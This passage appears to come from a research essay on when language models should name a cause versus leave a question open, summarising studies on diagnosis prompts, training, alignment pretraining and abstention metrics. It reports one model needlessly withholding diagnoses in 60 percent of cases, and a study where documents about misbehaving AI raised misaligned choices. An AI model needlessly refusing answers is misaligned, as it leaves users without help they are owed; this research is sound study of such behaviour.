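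Averaged over three datasets, the small model Qwen3-4B answered every part of the question correctly in about 4 percent of attempts with ordinary prompts and in 20 percent with the new prompts. The new prompts also put the components with the rarest signals first and stated when each signal began, so the profiles may not account for all of the improvement.

Lee, Park and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of its own answers that began with the same analysis but reached different diagnoses. This raised the average to 33 percent. In one incident, the untrained model mentioned the faulty machine while reasoning in seven of eight attempts but chose it only once, while the trained model chose it all eight times. As in the medical cases, the final decision was often worse than the analysis before it.

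These results suggest that some unsupported causes come from misleading input, which could affect any kind of document. But every test incident contained a fault, so we don't know whether fault-free profiles would also help a model recognize that its evidence is insufficient.

### Changing the training documents

If models learn from finished documents to expect a conclusion, developers could pretrain them on more documents that end without one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the effects of such a change could survive post-training. However, its experiments concern alignment, or whether an AI system behaves as people intend, rather than whether models leave questions open.

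Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1 percent of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. When asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the base model trained without the added documents chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9 percent of the time. After identical post-training, and with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 34 and 9 percent, respectively.

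The opposite effect did not persist. Documents about misbehaving AI systems raised the rate at which the base model chose the misaligned action from 45 to 51 percent, but after post-training that model chose it less often than the ordinary model did. What a model learns in pretraining can therefore last through post-training, but developers can't assume it will.

Researchers could use the same design to study closure by adding incident reports without a known cause and papers with null results. Registered reports would be useful because many have null results. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last tenth of base model training gave most of the benefit, so the experiment might not require training a model from scratch.

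The added documents would have to show when to leave a question open. For example, if the invented company archive covered every incident, a model trained on it could learn that the cause is unlikely to be known when the logs have a gap. If developers instead added open endings at random, a model might learn to write "cause unknown" even when the logs clearly show the cause.

### The cost of needless abstention

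A model that always answers "cause unknown" never names an unsupported cause, but it is useless. To measure this cost, researchers need pairs of cases that differ only in whether the evidence is sufficient. They can then calculate

discrimination = share of unanswerable cases left open − share of answerable cases left open

A model that always abstains scores zero, as does one that never abstains. Suppose one model leaves open 90 percent of unanswerable outages and 60 percent of answerable ones, while a second leaves open 60 percent of unanswerable outages and 5 percent of answerable ones. The first names fewer unsupported causes, but the second is better at telling the two kinds of outage apart, so it scores 55 points (60 minus 5) and the first scores 30 (90 minus 60).

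The downside was small for four of the five models that received a safety instruction on the medical exam questions, but it was large for Claude Opus 4.8 in the test by Feng and colleagues. The model answered too early in only 11 percent of cases, but in 60 percent it never gave a diagnosis, even after seeing every finding. Most of these abstentions were unnecessary, since with the review system it left only 8 percent of cases unanswered and its accuracy rose from 34 to 85 percent, without an increase in early answers.

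An honest refusal can also disrupt the software that receives it. In all 40 trials where Usman's form required an answer about the missing replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained in prose why it could not give one. A program expecting a completed form would treat that as an error. In the phone call test, Claude Opus 4.8 instead returned its own short form with the status "insufficient data" and a reason, which a program could handle more easily.

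A remedy may also make a model better at noticing missing information without making it abstain. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores noticing and abstaining separately. In the payment example, a model could notice the gap, writing in the timeline that the logs don't explain the timeouts, and still blame the connection pool under "Root cause".

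More evidence can reduce abstention without encouraging guesses. Gaikwad and Pandey count every abstention by CoreSec as a miss because a cause existed. Over three years, its abstention rate fell from 10 to 1.5 percent, almost entirely because engineers added data sources that filled gaps in what the system could observe.
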